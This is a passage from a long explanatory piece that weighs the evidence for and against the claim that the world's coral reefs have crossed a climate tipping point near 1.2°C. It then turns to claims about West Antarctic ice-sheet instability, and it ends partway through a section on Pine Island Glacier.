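The decline has come in steps that coincide with the global bleaching events, and repeated heatwaves could explain it without any feedback. In GCRMN's simulations, coral cover declines continually if major disturbances come more than once a decade, and since 2010 many regions have had one every four to six years. The simulations imply that if heatwaves stay that frequent at today's level of warming, coral will keep declining even if warming stops. This evidence comes from reefs themselves, so it is stronger than the comparison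 with 1.2°C as a sign that the world is already too warm for them. It does not show that the decline has become self-amplifying.

The next test has begun. *Super El Niño could bleach Pacific coral reefs* (Ilanko, 2026) reported in December that the World Meteorological Organization was forecasting marine heatwaves across the Pacific during a record-breaking El Niño, the natural warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years. Bleaching has started in the Pacific, according to Islands Business' *Super El Niño threatens Pacific coral reefs*. NOAA has linked every strong El Niño since 1998 with a global bleaching event. Surveys will take longer to show how much coral has died. On the Great Barrier Reef, for example, scientists assess the full effect of a summer's bleaching in the following year's survey.

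If this El Niño causes a fifth global bleaching event, it will come little more than a year after the fourth ended. The event would also be hard to date. Mark Eakin, a former head of coral monitoring at NOAA, said in April 2025 that heat stress might never again drop below the level that triggers a global event. Heat stress did drop below that level within months, but Derek Manzello, who coordinates NOAA's Coral Reef Watch, now expects reefs to bleach almost every year. His team plans to identify future events from bleaching that observers see on reefs.

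### Why the declaration came in 2025

Warming had already passed 1.2°C, the estimated tipping point for warm-water reefs, when the first Global Tipping Points Report appeared in 2023, and that estimate has not changed since. McField and colleagues give several reasons for waiting until 2025 to make the judgement. In 2023 they were not sure that warming would come so close to 1.5°C so soon. Then 2024 brought what they call a taste of a 1.5°C world, during the most severe bleaching event on record. They had also become more aware of how far warming would overshoot 1.5°C without much stronger cuts in emissions.

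Only one of these reasons, the bleaching event, is evidence about the state of reefs. The others concern future warming. They matter if the declaration means reefs face almost unavoidable loss, but not if it means reefs have already passed a threshold of 1.2°C.

A simpler justification is that, on the illustrative distribution, the chance of having passed the threshold is only 40% when warming first reaches the best estimate of 1.2°C, and more than doubles by 1.35°C. Announcing a crossing at 1.2°C would therefore have been premature. But by this reasoning the declaration should include a probability, and the report's sentence on reefs doesn't.

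### From "crossing" to "point of no return"

The report's wording was that reefs "are crossing" their tipping point, which the National Oceanography Centre (2025) changed to "are passing" in its summary. Both phrases describe a process, so they fit better with a tipping point that is an event taking time than with a temperature threshold, which has either been crossed or not.

Tim Lenton, who led the report, told the news agency AFP that he was "almost certain" that "we crossed" the tipping point for tropical reefs (Dawn, *World's coral reefs crossing survival limit, experts warn*, 2025). The illustrative figures of 85 to 93% are somewhat lower than what most people would understand by "almost certain". On the IPCC's scale, 93% would count as "very likely", and "virtually certain" starts at 99%.

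The AFP story's opening sentence went further, describing reefs as "almost certainly" past "a point of no return". Science Media Centre España's *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025) omitted "almost certainly" from its headline, although its text said that reefs would be lost "unless global warming is reversed". If people can still prevent that loss by reversing warming, reefs are not yet past the point of no return.

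Science News' *Coral collapse signals Earth's first climate tipping point* distinguished between a tipping point and a point of no return. It reported that the planet had "officially passed" its first tipping point, and that reefs were virtually certain to pass a point of no return even if warming stayed at 1.5°C. The word "officially" is a problem because no institution is responsible for certifying tipping points.

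McField and colleagues write that they are "not saying everything is now lost", and they argue that conservation matters more than ever. In their view, irreversible loss depends on how far and how long warming exceeds what reefs can tolerate. To keep working reefs "at meaningful scale", the world would have to bring warming back below 1.2°C after only a small overshoot, and eventually to about 1°C.

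That condition is hard to meet. Pearce-Kelly and colleagues cite a study in which corals fared little better when warming peaked at 2°C and returned to 1.5°C than when it stayed at 2°C. According to the Exeter report, current national commitments will probably take warming above 2°C before 2100. McField and colleagues say their task is to determine what reefs need, not whether it is feasible, but they believe methane cuts and large-scale removal of CO₂ could bring temperatures back down. Someone who accepted their account of reefs but thought such a return unrealistic, for reasons of energy and politics, would have to conclude that the loss of most reefs is unavoidable.

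GCRMN wrote in its August 2026 assessment that reefs "have not crossed a point of no return". This is consistent with the Q&A, which also leaves recovery open, but seems to directly contradict the headlines. A reader who saw only the headlines would think that reef scientists had reversed themselves within a year. The objection that the world's reefs may not share a single threshold is a separate issue, as is whether the stronger wording moves the public to act.

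### Who issued the judgement

The Exeter report's 160 authors came from 87 institutions in 23 countries. The Guardian's *Planet's 1st Climate Tipping Point Reached* noted that a fund of Amazon owner Jeff Bezos financed the report. The project's website lists the Bezos Earth Fund, the Quadrature Climate Foundation, the conservation group WWF and the British research agency ARIA among its sponsors and partners.

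The scientists timed the report for COP30, the United Nations climate conference of November 2025, and called on the leaders there to halve greenhouse gas emissions by 2030, among other demands. More than 640 scientists and 585 other signatories have endorsed a related statement, the Dartington Declaration. The signatures show how widely scientists share the concern, but they add no evidence about reefs.

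At the IPCC, by contrast, governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and outside experts and governments comment on successive drafts. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while the scientists make sure each sentence agrees with the underlying report. The IPCC also aims to inform policy without prescribing it. Review and approval take years, so an IPCC report could not have responded to the bleaching of 2024 as quickly as the Exeter report did, but governments cannot easily dismiss a sentence they have approved.

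Although its procedure is different, the IPCC has not been milder about reefs. Its 2018 projection for 1.2°C was bleaker than anything in the Q&A. Pearce-Kelly and colleagues also cite its 2022 report as finding that reefs in seven ocean systems had already reached tipping points for bleaching. The Exeter scientists added a present-tense claim about the world's reefs as a whole, and said the crossing was the first of its kind.

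GCRMN's judgement also carries weight because it holds the survey data. Its full report, *Status of Coral Reefs of the World*, edited by González-Rivero, Dallison and colleagues (2026), credits 218 authors and, for the first time in the network's history, external peer reviewers. Melanie McField, who co-wrote the Q&A's "yes", and Israel Muñiz-Castillo, who helped write the article that endorsed 1.2°C, are among its authors. This overlap suggests that the gap between "are crossing" and "have not crossed a point of no return" comes more from what each phrase means than from a dispute over the data.

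In October 2026, the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which assesses the risk that species and ecosystems will disappear, judged that the vast majority of shallow coral reefs could cease to function by 2075 (Tomassoni, 2026, *Most of the World’s Shallow Coral Reefs Could Collapse*). Because this forecast includes a date, later observations can check it.

NOAA's declarations about the bleaching event were more formal than the tipping-point declaration. NOAA confirmed the event in April 2024, after heat and bleaching had spread through the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans. Before declaring it over, Manzello's team waited through the southern summer of 2025–26 to make sure large-scale bleaching did not return. A recognised agency made both announcements, and observations could have shown either to be wrong. The tipping-point declaration included a threshold and a range, but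 no agreed test for withdrawing it.

The IPCC will return to the subject in its seventh assessment. In the outline governments agreed in early 2025, the physical science volume has a chapter on abrupt changes, unlikely but high-impact events, and critical thresholds, including tipping points. Another chapter covers overshoot, on which the hope for reefs described in the Q&A depends.

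## Is there one tipping point for the world's reefs?

The claim that the world's reefs are crossing a tipping point depends on four premises:

1. Reefs share a threshold that scientists can express as a level of global warming.
2. The threshold is near 1.2°C.
3. Beyond it, the decline of reefs feeds on itself.
4. Reefs could not recover on any useful timescale.

The scientists who object to the claim agree that warming is killing coral and that much more will die, but they doubt that the evidence supports its premises.

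### A shared threshold

Reefs differ in their species, their currents and the heat they are used to, so their thresholds probably differ too. Suppose the thresholds were spread evenly between 1.0 and 2.0°C of global warming. At 1.4°C, 40% of reefs would have passed theirs, and each further tenth of a degree would add another 10% of reefs. Even if each reef collapsed abruptly, the number of living reefs worldwide would fall steadily as the planet warmed, with no single global tipping point.

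A single number is therefore informative only if the thresholds are close together. *Systematic review of the uncertainty of coral reef futures under climate change* explains that reefs count as a "regional" tipping element, in which feedbacks act locally but many places could tip at about the same time. Pearce-Kelly and colleagues see signs of this in local losses that now add up to die-offs more than 1,000 kilometres across, for example in the western and central Indian Ocean and on the Great Barrier Reef.

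Long-term records show that reefs have fared differently under the same global warming. Average coral cover worldwide fell from 30.2% of the reef surface in 1980–2009 to 27.3% in 2020–2024, according to Reef Check's *Landmark Global Report Shows Coral Reefs in Decline* (2026). Down To Earth's *Caribbean coral reefs have halved since 1980s as heat, disease intensify* reports that cover in the Caribbean fell by 48% between 1980 and 2024. Sweet, Beger and colleagues report in *Tropical and subtropical coral reefs*, a chapter of the United Nations' third World Ocean Assessment, that cover in the Persian Gulf dropped from 27% to 12% in three years, while East Asia had more coral in 2019 than in 1983. They also report that reefs in the Mozambique Channel held up surprisingly well while those in Kenya and Tanzania degraded severely.

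Tim McClanahan of the Wildlife Conservation Society argues that most predictions are too coarse to capture such differences, because they often use only a few temperature variables. His team trained a machine-learning model on data from 1,000 field studies and many small-scale environmental variables. According to the Ecological Society of America's *Rising Temperatures Threaten Reefs* (2024), the model gave a more varied outlook than earlier work and challenged the more severe of the earlier predictions. The choice of variables seems to matter more than finer detail, since the fine-scale heat models that Pearce-Kelly and colleagues cite predict even greater losses than the coarse ones. But a model trained on today's reefs may fail in water hotter than any of them has experienced.

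Hillebrand and colleagues (2020) raised a broader challenge in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*. They looked for thresholds across ecology, using 4,601 measured effects of warming, fishing, fertiliser and other pressures from 36 data sets. If ecosystems have thresholds, their responses should vary more once some have tipped, and should eventually form two clusters. The size of the response changed with the pressure in 23 of the data sets, but its variability changed significantly in only eight, and none showed two clusters. The researchers concluded that scientists should stop expecting to find thresholds they can use to manage nature.

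Only three of the 36 data sets fitted a new kind of response above some level of pressure, and one of them was the effect of warming on corals. The study is therefore weak evidence against thresholds in corals. It could also have missed many real thresholds, because modest random variation was enough to hide them in the team's own simulations. In a published reply, Lade and colleagues (2021) pointed out that pooling cases with different thresholds also hides them. Individual reefs could therefore still have thresholds, but the reply does not support a single threshold for all of them.

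Some reefs might avoid tipping altogether. Emily Darling, also of the Wildlife Conservation Society, and Melissa Wright of Bloomberg Philanthropies objected to the declaration within weeks. *Vive la resilient* (Darling and Wright, 2025) described reefs that resist heat or recover from it, typically in places with strong currents, healthy fish populations and links to cooler, deeper water.

Pearce-Kelly and colleagues doubt that such refuges will last. They cite projections in which almost every reef exceeds the limit for at least one of the main pressures, and they find little recent support for refuges in deep water or at higher latitudes. Maria Beger, who worked on a detailed search for refuges, told Inside Climate News (*Warming Ocean Leaves No Safe Havens for Coral Reefs*) that people should "stop pretending that something is going to save us". Recent heatwaves support these doubts in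 several places. Sweet and colleagues report that scientists considered the South Atlantic a refuge until a 50-day heatwave in 2019 killed 80 to 90% of its dominant reef-building corals. One Tree Reef, a protected site far out on the Great Barrier Reef, lost 53% of its monitored colonies in the latest bleaching event.

Shrinking refuges show that reefs are in danger generally, but not that they share a single threshold. The International Union for Conservation of Nature reached its equally bleak forecast for 2075 without relying on a common threshold. It assessed 127 major reef ecosystems and found 96% of them in trouble, according to Tomassoni.

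### The heat corals can stand

Even pessimists give estimates other than 1.2°C. David Obura, who chairs the United Nations' expert panel on biodiversity, said the point at which reefs would "fall off the cliff" "may be at 1.5 or 1.8 or 2.1" degrees (Mongabay's *Safe havens for coral reefs will disappear as oceans warm, study says* (2022)). Sweet and colleagues describe 1 to 1.5°C as a critical range for functional reefs, but also cite evidence that reefs might survive to 2100 without drastic change if warming stays at or below 2°C.

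Vogt-Vincent, McManus and Toonen made the most direct attack on the estimate in July 2026. In *Global coral reef collapse is not inevitable*, they argue that the status of any reef tipping point is uncertain, and that overstating confidence damages trust in scientists and makes conservation less likely. Vogt-Vincent explains the reasoning in a commentary for the University of Oxford.

He explains that projections of near-total loss usually start from degree heating weeks. Climate models show that even if warming stops at 2°C, most reefs will experience at least 8 degree heating weeks almost every year by the end of the century. Widespread death can begin at that level, and coral needs years to recover, so hardly any reefs survive in the projections.

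But the measure counts heat above a fixed historical baseline, which amounts to assuming that corals never adapt. For example, a reef whose warmest month used to average 28°C accumulates 8 degree heating weeks after four weeks at 30°C. If its corals can now stand an extra 0.5°C, the same heat stresses them only as much as 6 would have before. If they can stand an extra 1°C, the figure is 4, a level associated with bleaching more than with widespread death. Vogt-Vincent writes that corals already survive heat that caused serious mortality half a century ago, and that experiments suggest much more scope for adaptation. He concludes that reefs could begin to recover after 2050 if warming stays within 2°C, but he thinks severe decline will continue under current policies and that the outlook for the Atlantic is worse.

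The strongest experimental evidence for his side comes from Hawaii. In *Experimental coral reef communities transform yet persist under mitigated future ocean warming*, Jury, Bahr and colleagues (2024) stocked 40 outdoor tanks with eight common coral species, reef rubble, fish and snails, and ran unfiltered water from the neighbouring reef through them for two years. They kept ten tanks at present conditions, warmed ten by 2°C, acidified ten, and did both to the last ten. Because the 2°C was added to present temperatures, it corresponded to about 3°C above pre-industrial levels. The heated corals experienced heat stress of about 24 degree heating weeks a year, more than the 15 to 22 that reefs in Florida and on the Great Barrier Reef accumulated in 2023–24.

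Coral survival was about 35% lower in the heated tanks than in the unheated ones, whereas some projections implied that almost all of the heated corals would die. Coral cover grew from 3% to about 21% in the heated tanks and to about 40% in the others. Even with both heat and acid, the communities still built limestone at 56% of the normal rate, and the total number of species did not change significantly. Survival varied widely between species. Nearly all the heated colonies of *Pocillopora meandrina* died, while more than 90% of *Porites evermanni* survived.

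This result is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit at 1.2°C for corals themselves, but it is weaker evidence about whole reefs. The tanks began almost empty, so rising cover showed that survivors could grow, not that a mature reef would keep its coral. The researchers acknowledge that their results may underestimate future decline because they put adult corals in by hand, and young corals are often more sensitive to heat. *Physiological acclimatization in Hawaiian corals following a 22-month shift* reports that most surviving *Montipora capitata* had bleached and were using more energy than they took in, which suggests that some would not have lived much longer.

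Obura also told Mongabay that Hawaii's reefs have already lost many sensitive corals, so the eight species in the experiment may be unusually tough. He added that the tanks did not simulate further shocks, such as a sudden temperature spike or a wave of pollution, and he thought ten years would be more informative than two.

Pearce-Kelly and colleagues accept that corals can adapt but expect strong warming to outpace them. The Hawaiian team's later work supports part of this view. For four years, the team followed corals of two species that had spent more than two years in heated water. These corals survived natural heatwaves no better than corals from unheated tanks. A third species does gain tolerance with experience. Jury and colleagues conclude that the others must adapt largely through natural selection, as sensitive corals die and tougher ones replace them.

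If corals adapt at all, the threshold depends on the speed of warming as well as its level, as it did for the AMOC in climate models. Corals might tolerate 1.5°C of warming if it took several centuries but not if it took only one. A threshold of 1.2°C could therefore be about right for the current pace of warming without being a permanent limit.

### Feedback or repeated damage

Heatwaves can nearly wipe out a reef without any feedback. Suppose each one kills 30% of the coral and the survivors then expand by 5% a year. With ten years between heatwaves, coral grows by 14% over each cycle, because 0.7 × 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.14. With five years, it shrinks by 11%, and a reef with 28% cover falls below 10% in about 50 years. Coral cover holds steady if the interval is a little over seven years. In this example, whether the coral grows or shrinks depends only on how often heatwaves come, and if they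 became rarer, it would grow back at the same 5% a year.

A feedback changes how fast a reef recovers. If coral stopped growing back whenever its cover fell below 10%, because seaweed had taken the space or too few larvae were arriving, cover would stay low even after the heatwaves ended. Researchers can test for a feedback by measuring how fast coral recovers on badly damaged reefs when the water stays cool.

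There is good theoretical reason to expect such traps. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes how living coral creates the complex surfaces on which more coral thrives, while seaweed hinders coral's return, so a reef may have two stable states. In *Coral Reef Resilience, Tipping Points and the Strength of Herbivory*, Holbrook, Schmitt and colleagues (2016) looked for the boundary between these states in a multi-year field experiment on Moorea, in French Polynesia. They found a sharp threshold in grazing, below which seaweed was no longer kept under control. But the fish on Moorea's reefs grazed far more than this minimum, which is consistent with how quickly those reefs had recovered in the past.

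The boundary on Moorea is a level of grazing, and warming is only one thing that could push a reef across it. In the Caribbean, the loss of grazing sea urchins and other herbivores helped seaweed increase by 85%, according to Down To Earth. The region is the best candidate for a large-scale shift from coral to seaweed, though disease, fishing and pollution contributed to the change. Worldwide, seaweed cover remains low.

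Evidence for failing larval supply is more local. On one of the Chagos reefs, the sponge that keeps larvae from settling covered more than 80% of the surface, according to Pearce-Kelly and colleagues. They think even that reef could recover if it goes a long time without heat stress and the rubble is gradually removed. The feedback at Chagos may delay recovery by decades.

Other reefs have recovered quickly. Darling and Wright report that reefs in Fiji lost more than half their hard coral to a cyclone and returned almost to their former level within four years. A cyclone tests reefs differently from a heatwave, though, because it leaves the surrounding water cool. Mike Emslie of the Australian Institute of Marine Science told Oceanographic Magazine that Scott Reef, off north-western Australia, has recovered after disturbances that include the mass bleaching of 2016. Monitoring also found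 recovery in South Asia and the western Indian Ocean (Hobson, 2026, in *See How Much Corals Have Declined in Just 40 Years*).

In Seychelles, whether reefs seem to be recovering or declining depends on which reefs and years are considered. Darling and Wright say the country's reefs recovered faster from the 2016 heatwave than from the one in 1998, which would suggest growing resilience. But Sweet and colleagues list Seychelles among the places where recent bleaching caused severe degradation.

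These cases rule out a feedback that prevents every damaged reef from recovering. A feedback could still prevent recovery on reefs with few surviving adult corals or few grazing fish, and more frequent heatwaves would create more reefs like that. Worldwide, the evidence so far fits repeated damage at least as well as a self-reinforcing decline.

### The prospects for recovery

Before writing their 2026 critique, Vogt-Vincent and McManus worked on a model that includes evolution. *Anthropogenic climate change will likely outpace coral range expansion* (Vogt-Vincent, Pringle and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which divides the shallow sea into 87,965 patches, each with up to four types of coral. Two types represent the rich communities of true reefs, and two represent simpler communities that tolerate a wider range of temperatures. Larvae drift between patches on ocean currents, and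 the temperature each population prefers can evolve. The team ran the model with projections from 12 climate models.

| Emissions | Change in all coral by 2100 | Change in reef communities | Low point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −25% | −34% | About 2060 |
| Intermediate | −58% | −71% | About 2080 |
| Very high | −92% | −96 to −100% | Near zero by 2100 |

The changes are relative to 2010–2019. Under intermediate emissions, the average combines losses of all coral that range from 41 to 71%, depending on the climate model.

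The model's results support both sides. They contradict the forecasts of near-total loss, except under very high emissions. But under intermediate emissions, the temperatures that corals prefer lag about 1.5°C behind sea temperatures. This lag is what Pearce-Kelly and colleagues mean when they say warming may outpace adaptation. Christopher Cornwall, a marine biologist in New Zealand, helped write both their article and the model study. The model may be somewhat optimistic, since it simulated a fall in coral cover of 2.0 percentage points between 2005–2009 and 2015–2019, while surveys found a fall of 3.2.

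In the model, coral cover returns to today's level around 2500 if temperature and acidity stay constant after 2100. New reefs at higher latitudes form far too late to compensate, with less than 25 square kilometres appearing this century. Vogt-Vincent writes that reefs could begin recovering after 2050, but that recovery would take centuries. People who depend on a reef for food could reasonably call the loss irreversible, even though an ecologist would not.

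Living coral is also just one part of a reef. The limestone structure shelters fish and breaks waves, and it lasts only if corals and algae build it faster than animals and chemistry wear it away. Cornwall, Timmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Persistence of coral reef structures into the twenty-first century*, combined global data on reef growth with measurements of how warming and acidification affect building and erosion. They expect only reefs with heat-adapted corals to keep growing.

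Two of the researchers, Cornwall and Timmerman, explain what this would take in *The future remains bleak for corals*. If corals' heat tolerance keeps pace with warming under low to moderate emissions, the world loses about 36% of its coral and reefs grow somewhat more slowly. If spreading tolerant corals depends on restoration, people would need to restore about half of all reefs, which the two call unlikely. Otherwise reefs erode even under low to moderate emissions. The 36% figure, sometimes taken as hopeful news, assumes that adaptation keeps up, which is disputed.

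Restoration results so far are discouraging. Mulà and colleagues (2025) found that bleaching had already affected more than half of recently restored sites. The 2023–24 heatwave destroyed many replanted corals in the Caribbean along with wild ones, according to Down To Earth's *Massive marine heatwave caused Caribbean coral reefs to collapse much faster*. Atlantic reefs as a whole are in the worst position. *Reduced Atlantic reef growth past 2 °C warming amplifies sea-level impacts* used fossil reefs to estimate growth at more than 400 sites in the tropical western Atlantic. It predicts that over 70% of reefs there will be eroding by 2040, and at least 99% by 2100 if warming exceeds 2°C. A declaration limited to the Atlantic would have had much better support than a global one.

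Part of the disagreement is about the word "reef". Jury and colleagues called the communities in their heated tanks "novel calcifying" reef systems. Obura replied that such ecosystems are not coral reefs, and that their appearance is "not far from" what others mean by collapse. Darling and Wright expect future reefs rather similar to those Obura expects, but they call this "change, not collapse". They expect reefs to be smaller, flatter and slower-growing, with mostly heat-tolerant species.

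In the model, simpler coral communities expand by 41% this century under intermediate emissions, mostly by replacing richer ones, so a survey of coral cover alone would understate the loss of reefs. By Pearce-Kelly and colleagues' definition, a working reef needs both growing limestone and about 10% coral cover. The heated tanks roughly met both conditions after two years, though with fewer kinds of coral. Many of the eroding reefs that Cornwall and colleagues expect would not meet both conditions.

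### Observations that could decide between them

The two sides disagree most about the 1.2°C threshold and how likely reefs are to recover, and both questions depend on how fast corals become more tolerant of heat. Frequent enough heatwaves could destroy reefs even without a common threshold or a self-amplifying decline, so those two issues matter less to the dispute than they seem to.

The sea surface over reefs has warmed by about 0.2°C per decade since 1985. Corals have to gain tolerance at that rate just to keep their heat stress from growing. Researchers can use the El Niño now under way to test whether corals have become more tolerant, by comparing death rates with those at the same number of degree heating weeks in 2023–25. The comparison has to be within species, and should follow known populations where possible, because a lower death rate for whole reefs could simply mean that the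 most sensitive corals died last time.

Researchers could test whether a feedback has taken hold by monitoring badly damaged reefs during a few years of cool water. If larvae settle and coral grows on them as fast as on healthier reefs, the damage has been rising and falling with the heat. If the reefs stay bare, especially across whole regions with plenty of grazing fish, the case for a self-amplifying decline becomes much stronger. These cool periods are getting rarer, so monitoring teams may have few chances to run this test.

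Judging collapse will take longer. Under the ten-year rule in Pearce-Kelly and colleagues' definition, a reef that lost its coral in 2024 cannot count as collapsed before 2034. By then long-term warming will probably have passed 1.5°C. If most reefs in the Indian and Pacific Oceans still have well over 10% coral cover and their limestone is still growing, defenders of the 1.2°C threshold will have to say how much longer they expect the damage to lag behind the warming. If cover there has fallen to Caribbean levels even among the heat-tolerant species, Vogt-Vincent and colleagues' hope of recovery after 2050 will be hard to justify.

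## Claims that ice sheets have passed a point of no return

Divers can count dead corals within months of a heatwave, but an ice sheet takes centuries to collapse, so declaring one lost requires models of its future as well as a few decades of satellite measurements. Scientists have described parts of West Antarctica as past the point of no return since 2014, and a university made the same claim about Greenland in a 2020 press release. Later evidence supports a narrower claim about West Antarctica and very little of the claim about Greenland.

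### How retreat can feed itself

Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock far below sea level, and in many places the rock slopes down towards the interior. John Mercer warned in 1978 that global warming could make this ice sheet collapse. Glaciologists call the mechanism marine ice-sheet instability. It works at the grounding line, where a glacier flowing into the sea lifts off its bed and floats:

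1. Warm seawater melts the floating ice from below, and the grounding line retreats inland.
2. Because the bed deepens inland, the ice at the new grounding line is thicker.
3. Thicker ice flows out to sea faster.
4. Snowfall no longer replaces the ice that leaves, so the glacier thins, more of it floats, and the grounding line retreats again.

A rough calculation shows how strong this feedback can be. Ice is about 89% as dense as seawater, so at a grounding line 1,000 metres below sea level the ice is about 1,120 metres thick. In Christian Schoof's 2007 theory, the outflow from an ice sheet with nothing holding it back grows with that thickness raised to a power of about 4.75.

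Suppose snowfall exactly replaces the ice that a glacier sends to sea, and the grounding line then retreats 20 kilometres over a bed that deepens inland by 10 metres per kilometre. The line is now 1,200 metres deep instead of 1,000, the ice there is 20% thicker, and the outflow is about 2.4 times what it was. If the bed rose inland at the same rate, the line would be at 800 metres and the outflow would fall by about 65%. The glacier would then thicken and the grounding line would move back toward the sea.

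Most real glaciers feed a floating ice shelf, which slows the ice behind it by rubbing against the sides of a bay or catching on bumps in the seabed. Glaciologists call this buttressing. The first part of *The stability of present-day Antarctic grounding lines* (Hill, Urruty and colleagues, 2023) explains that a buttressed grounding line can be stable even where the bed deepens inland. A map of the bed can therefore show that a glacier is vulnerable, but not that it has become unstable.

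For a glacier of this kind, "threshold" can refer to the ocean temperature above which the grounding line has no stable position near its present one, or to the place on the bed beyond which the grounding line's retreat sustains itself. The ocean can pass the critical temperature centuries before the grounding line reaches the critical place, and much of the dispute over West Antarctica comes from this delay.

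### West Antarctica and the word "unstoppable"

Two papers published in May 2014 examined the glaciers that flow into the Amundsen Sea, where West Antarctica is losing most of its ice. In one, Rignot and colleagues used satellite radar to measure how far the grounding lines had moved between 1992 and 2011. Thwaites Glacier had retreated 14 kilometres along its fast-flowing core, and the smaller Smith and Kohler glaciers up to 35 kilometres. The glaciers had retreated along beds that deepen inland, and the team found no major obstacle to further retreat upstream. NASA announced that the loss of these glaciers "appears unstoppable", and Eric Rignot said they had "passed the point of no return".

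Joughin, Smith and Medley (2014), in *Marine Ice Sheet Collapse Potentially Under Way for the Thwaites Glacier Basin*, simulated the glacier's future under different rates of ocean melting. In nearly all the runs, early-stage collapse had already begun. The glacier added less than 0.25 millimetres a year to sea level this century, and rapid collapse, at more than 1 millimetre a year, began after 200 to 900 years.

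"Unstoppable" means that the loss is committed, the last of the four senses of "crossed". The satellite measurements could not support that claim. They showed glaciers retreating over the kind of bed on which retreat can cause further retreat, but an ocean warm enough to keep melting the ice would produce the same pattern without any instability. Joughin and colleagues came closer, claiming that a self-amplifying change was probably under way. The "potentially" in their title was fair to the evidence, but many headlines omitted it.

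#### Pushing the ice to see whether it returns

Hill and colleagues used three ice-sheet models to run the first systematic test of whether the retreat was already self-sustaining. They warmed the modelled ocean by 1, 3 or 5°C for 20 years to push the grounding lines inland. They then restored present-day temperatures and checked whether the lines moved back over the next 80 years, or up to 480 years in the 5°C runs. A sudden warming of 5°C is unrealistic, but its only purpose was to move the grounding lines in the Amundsen Sea by about 10 kilometres.

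At Pine Island Glacier, the largest push destroyed the whole ice shelf in all three models. The shelf then grew back, and the grounding line returned to its original position. Thwaites recovered too, although in one model it took about 500 years. Across Antarctica, the flow of ice over the grounding lines returned to within 3.5% of its original value. Hill and colleagues concluded that marine ice-sheet instability was not causing the present retreat.

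Strictly speaking, only a system in balance can be stable or unstable, and the real ice sheet is losing ice. For two of the models, the team therefore adjusted snowfall and melting until the ice stopped changing. The largest adjustments were in the Amundsen Sea, where the real losses are greatest. The test's weakness is that the team had to assume these adjustments did not shift the critical places on the bed. But runs with little or no adjustment gave the same result, as did the third model, in which the ice was still changing when the push began.

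None of the models included cracks spreading through the ice shelves or natural swings in ocean temperature, both of which could make the real glaciers less stable. The agreement between three models is still good evidence that a self-amplifying change was not yet under way. But the test lasted a few centuries at most and began from today's grounding lines, so it does not show that the present climate is safe.

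#### Ten thousand years of today's climate

In the companion study, the second part of *The stability of present-day Antarctic grounding lines*, Reese, Garbe and colleagues (2023) used one of the three models to build 15 versions of the ice sheet. They ran each from 1850 to 2015 and then for another 10,000 years under a constant present-day climate. Thwaites collapsed in all 15 runs, and Pine Island Glacier retreated in 12. Antarctica lost enough ice to raise sea level by about 2.7 to 3.5 metres, but the rise was at most 8 centimetres by 2300 and never faster than 0.9 millimetres a year.

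To find out when the retreat became irreversible, the team returned the climate to 1850 conditions at four different times.

| Years of present-day climate before the return to 1850 | Runs with irreversible retreat in the Amundsen Sea |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0 of 15 |
| 500 | 3 of 15 |
| 1,000 | 4 of 15 |
| 10,000 | 15 of 15 |

Reese and colleagues write that the region "has not tipped yet". In terms of the four senses, their model's climate had already exceeded the true threshold for Thwaites, but the self-amplifying change was still at least three centuries away. The loss was committed if the climate stayed the same, but returning to the climate of 1850 within 300 years would avoid it. That would require far more cooling than any government plans, and the experiment doesn't show whether a realistic amount would be enough.

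The 300-year margin may be too generous, because the model versions behind it lose ice too slowly. The team began with 36 versions, each with a different combination of settings. They discarded 15 because West Antarctica collapsed even in a pre-industrial climate, and six more because the grounding lines in the Amundsen Sea ended up too far from the observed ones. Satellites recorded a loss equivalent to about 7.6 millimetres of sea level between 1992 and 2017, but eight of the remaining 15 versions lost no ice or gained some over nearly the same period.

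#### Starting from the observed losses

Van den Akker, Lipscomb and colleagues (2025), in *Present-day mass loss rates are a precursor for West Antarctic Ice Sheet collapse*, tried to remove this mismatch by tuning their model until it reproduced the rate of ice change measured by satellites, as well as the ice's thickness and speed. They then held ocean temperatures at present-day levels. Both Thwaites and Pine Island collapsed in every run. The grounding lines retreated slowly for several centuries, and then the ice sheet lost mass rapidly for about 200 years, raising sea level by about 3 millimetres a year. That is more than three times the fastest rate in Reese and colleagues' runs.

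The more important difference is that cooling may not prevent the collapse. The International Cryosphere Climate Initiative (ICCI), a group that brings research on snow and ice to climate negotiators, summarised the study in *Today's temperatures could cause large sea-level rise from West Antarctica* (2025). According to this summary, the two glaciers alone raised the sea by at least 1.2 metres, and an immediate return to pre-industrial temperatures slowed the collapse but in most cases did not prevent it. If that is right, the loss is probably committed in the strongest sense, because no realistic cooling would go further than a return to pre-industrial temperatures.

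The two teams' results probably differ because their simulations start from different conditions. Reese and colleagues assumed that the ice sheet was close to balance in 1850, so in their model, returning to the 1850 climate restores conditions in which the ice was stable. Van den Akker and colleagues started with ice that was already losing mass at the observed rate, so cooling had to overcome that loss. Matching the observed rate helps predict the next century or so. Whether it also helps determine if the loss is irreversible depends on why the ice is out of balance, and in particular on whether it was stable before industrial warming.

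Estimates of the critical temperature have meanwhile moved closer to present temperatures. Hill and colleagues cite a 2020 simulation in which West Antarctic grounding lines began a large-scale retreat at 1 to 2°C of global warming and returned to their modern positions only when temperatures fell to at least 1°C below the pre-industrial average, a very wide hysteresis. A modelling study from June 2025 put the threshold for irreversible collapse at 0 to 0.25°C of ocean warming above current levels, according to Space Daily's *Scientists say the West Antarctic Ice Sheet could collapse* (2026).

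The West Antarctic claim therefore has stronger support than it did in 2014, but the claim itself has changed. Several independent experiments now suggest that today's climate, if it lasted, would eventually destroy Thwaites. The case that its retreat is already self-sustaining is weaker than the 2014 publicity suggested, and the models disagree on whether cooling could still save it.

### Pine Island Glacier since the 1940s

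Scientists can check claims of instability against what has already happened at Pine Island Glacier. The glacier rested on a seabed ridge for hundreds of years. Sediment cores reviewed in *Detection and attribution of the role of anthropogenic climate change* (Bradley, Bett and colleagues, 2026) show that the present retreat began in the 1940s, when unusual winds probably drove warm deep water under the ice shelf. The shelf came off the ridge in the 1970s.

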